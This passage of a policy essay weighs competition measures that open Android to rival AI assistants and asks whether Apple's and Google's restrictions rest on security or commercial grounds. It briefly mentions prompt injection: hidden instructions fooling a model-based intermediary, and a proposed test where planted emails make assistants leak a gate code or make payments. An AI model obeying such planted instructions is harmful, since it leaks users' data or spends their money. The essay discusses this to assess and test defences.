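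If the operating system limits every assistant to two apps per session and asks the user before any payment, a careless assistant can do less damage and needs less trust. Apple makes a similar case for its proposed intermediary, and this part of its proposal deserves serious consideration. But Apple calls the intermediary "AI-native", and if a language model decides which requests are harmful, a hidden instruction may fool it too. The intermediary would also see what users ask of Apple's competitors, and a rival assistant could be no better at finding an old email than Apple's agent.

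### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

Vendors have given both security and commercial reasons for restricting access. In its May response, Apple complains of hijacked agents and of "free-riding" on technology that cost billions of dollars to develop. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, objects that the draft would amount to regulating Google as a public utility and would discourage innovation. These may be fair objections to a law, but they don't show that a rival's assistant is dangerous.

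A vendor with a real security reason for a restriction should be able to name the attack it prevents and be willing to test its own assistant against that attack. Google could run Gemini and each applicant on the same phone, with the same planted emails and the same confirmations, and publish the results. If a rival leaked the gate code in 30% of runs and Gemini in 3%, few people would object to refusing the rival access. If both leaked it in 10% of runs and only the rival had to wait for access, the restriction would look commercially motivated.

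It would also help to know whether a narrower restriction would be enough. For example, an assistant that often fails with payments could lose access to payments but still make shopping lists. Apple could address much of the suspicion about its intermediary by routing Siri's requests through it as well. In its June announcement, Apple said that rivals would get the same features as Siri AI, but not that Siri would also have to use the intermediary.

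Outsiders may not get much of this evidence. According to *Keeping the Gate*, the draft measures would have required Google to supply publishable versions of its progress reports throughout the process. The final measures require this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and Google must supply publishable versions of the others only if the Commission asks. The measures also specify less about the exact programming interfaces that Google must open and more about the results that rivals should get. This leaves engineers free to find a safer design, but a rival can't prove unequal treatment just by calling an interface and seeing it fail. Someone has to compare how well Gemini and the rival perform the same task.

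### Can an app refuse an agent that its user has authorised?

The Commission's decision lets app developers limit two of the features. Rivals can search only the stored data that both the developer and the user have chosen to share, and can call only the functions that both have made available. Google has less freedom as a developer because it must open certain of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps.

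For screen automation, the method Doubao used, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app's. The decision binds Google, but it doesn't require a bank or messaging app to serve an agent that uses this method. An app that detects such an agent could still log the user out, as WeChat did.

Users have a strong claim to delegate to an assistant what they are allowed to do themselves. A person who can't hold a phone steady may depend on software to press the buttons, and an app that blocks all automated taps may shut that person out. The claim is weaker when delegation affects other people. A bank may have to refund a payment that an assistant was tricked into making, and other people's messages in a group chat are not the user's alone to share.

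An app can more easily defend refusing some of an agent's actions than refusing all of them. A bank, for example, could let an agent read the balance but require the customer to approve transfers in person. To do this with screen automation, the bank would need to know that an agent was acting, and preferably which one, but it currently receives only taps and text. Android could pass on the assistant's identity, as it does when an assistant calls a declared function. However, Alibaba could then use that information to admit its own assistant to its shops and block Doubao, so a regulator would have to ask the app's developer for the evidence it now asks Google to provide.
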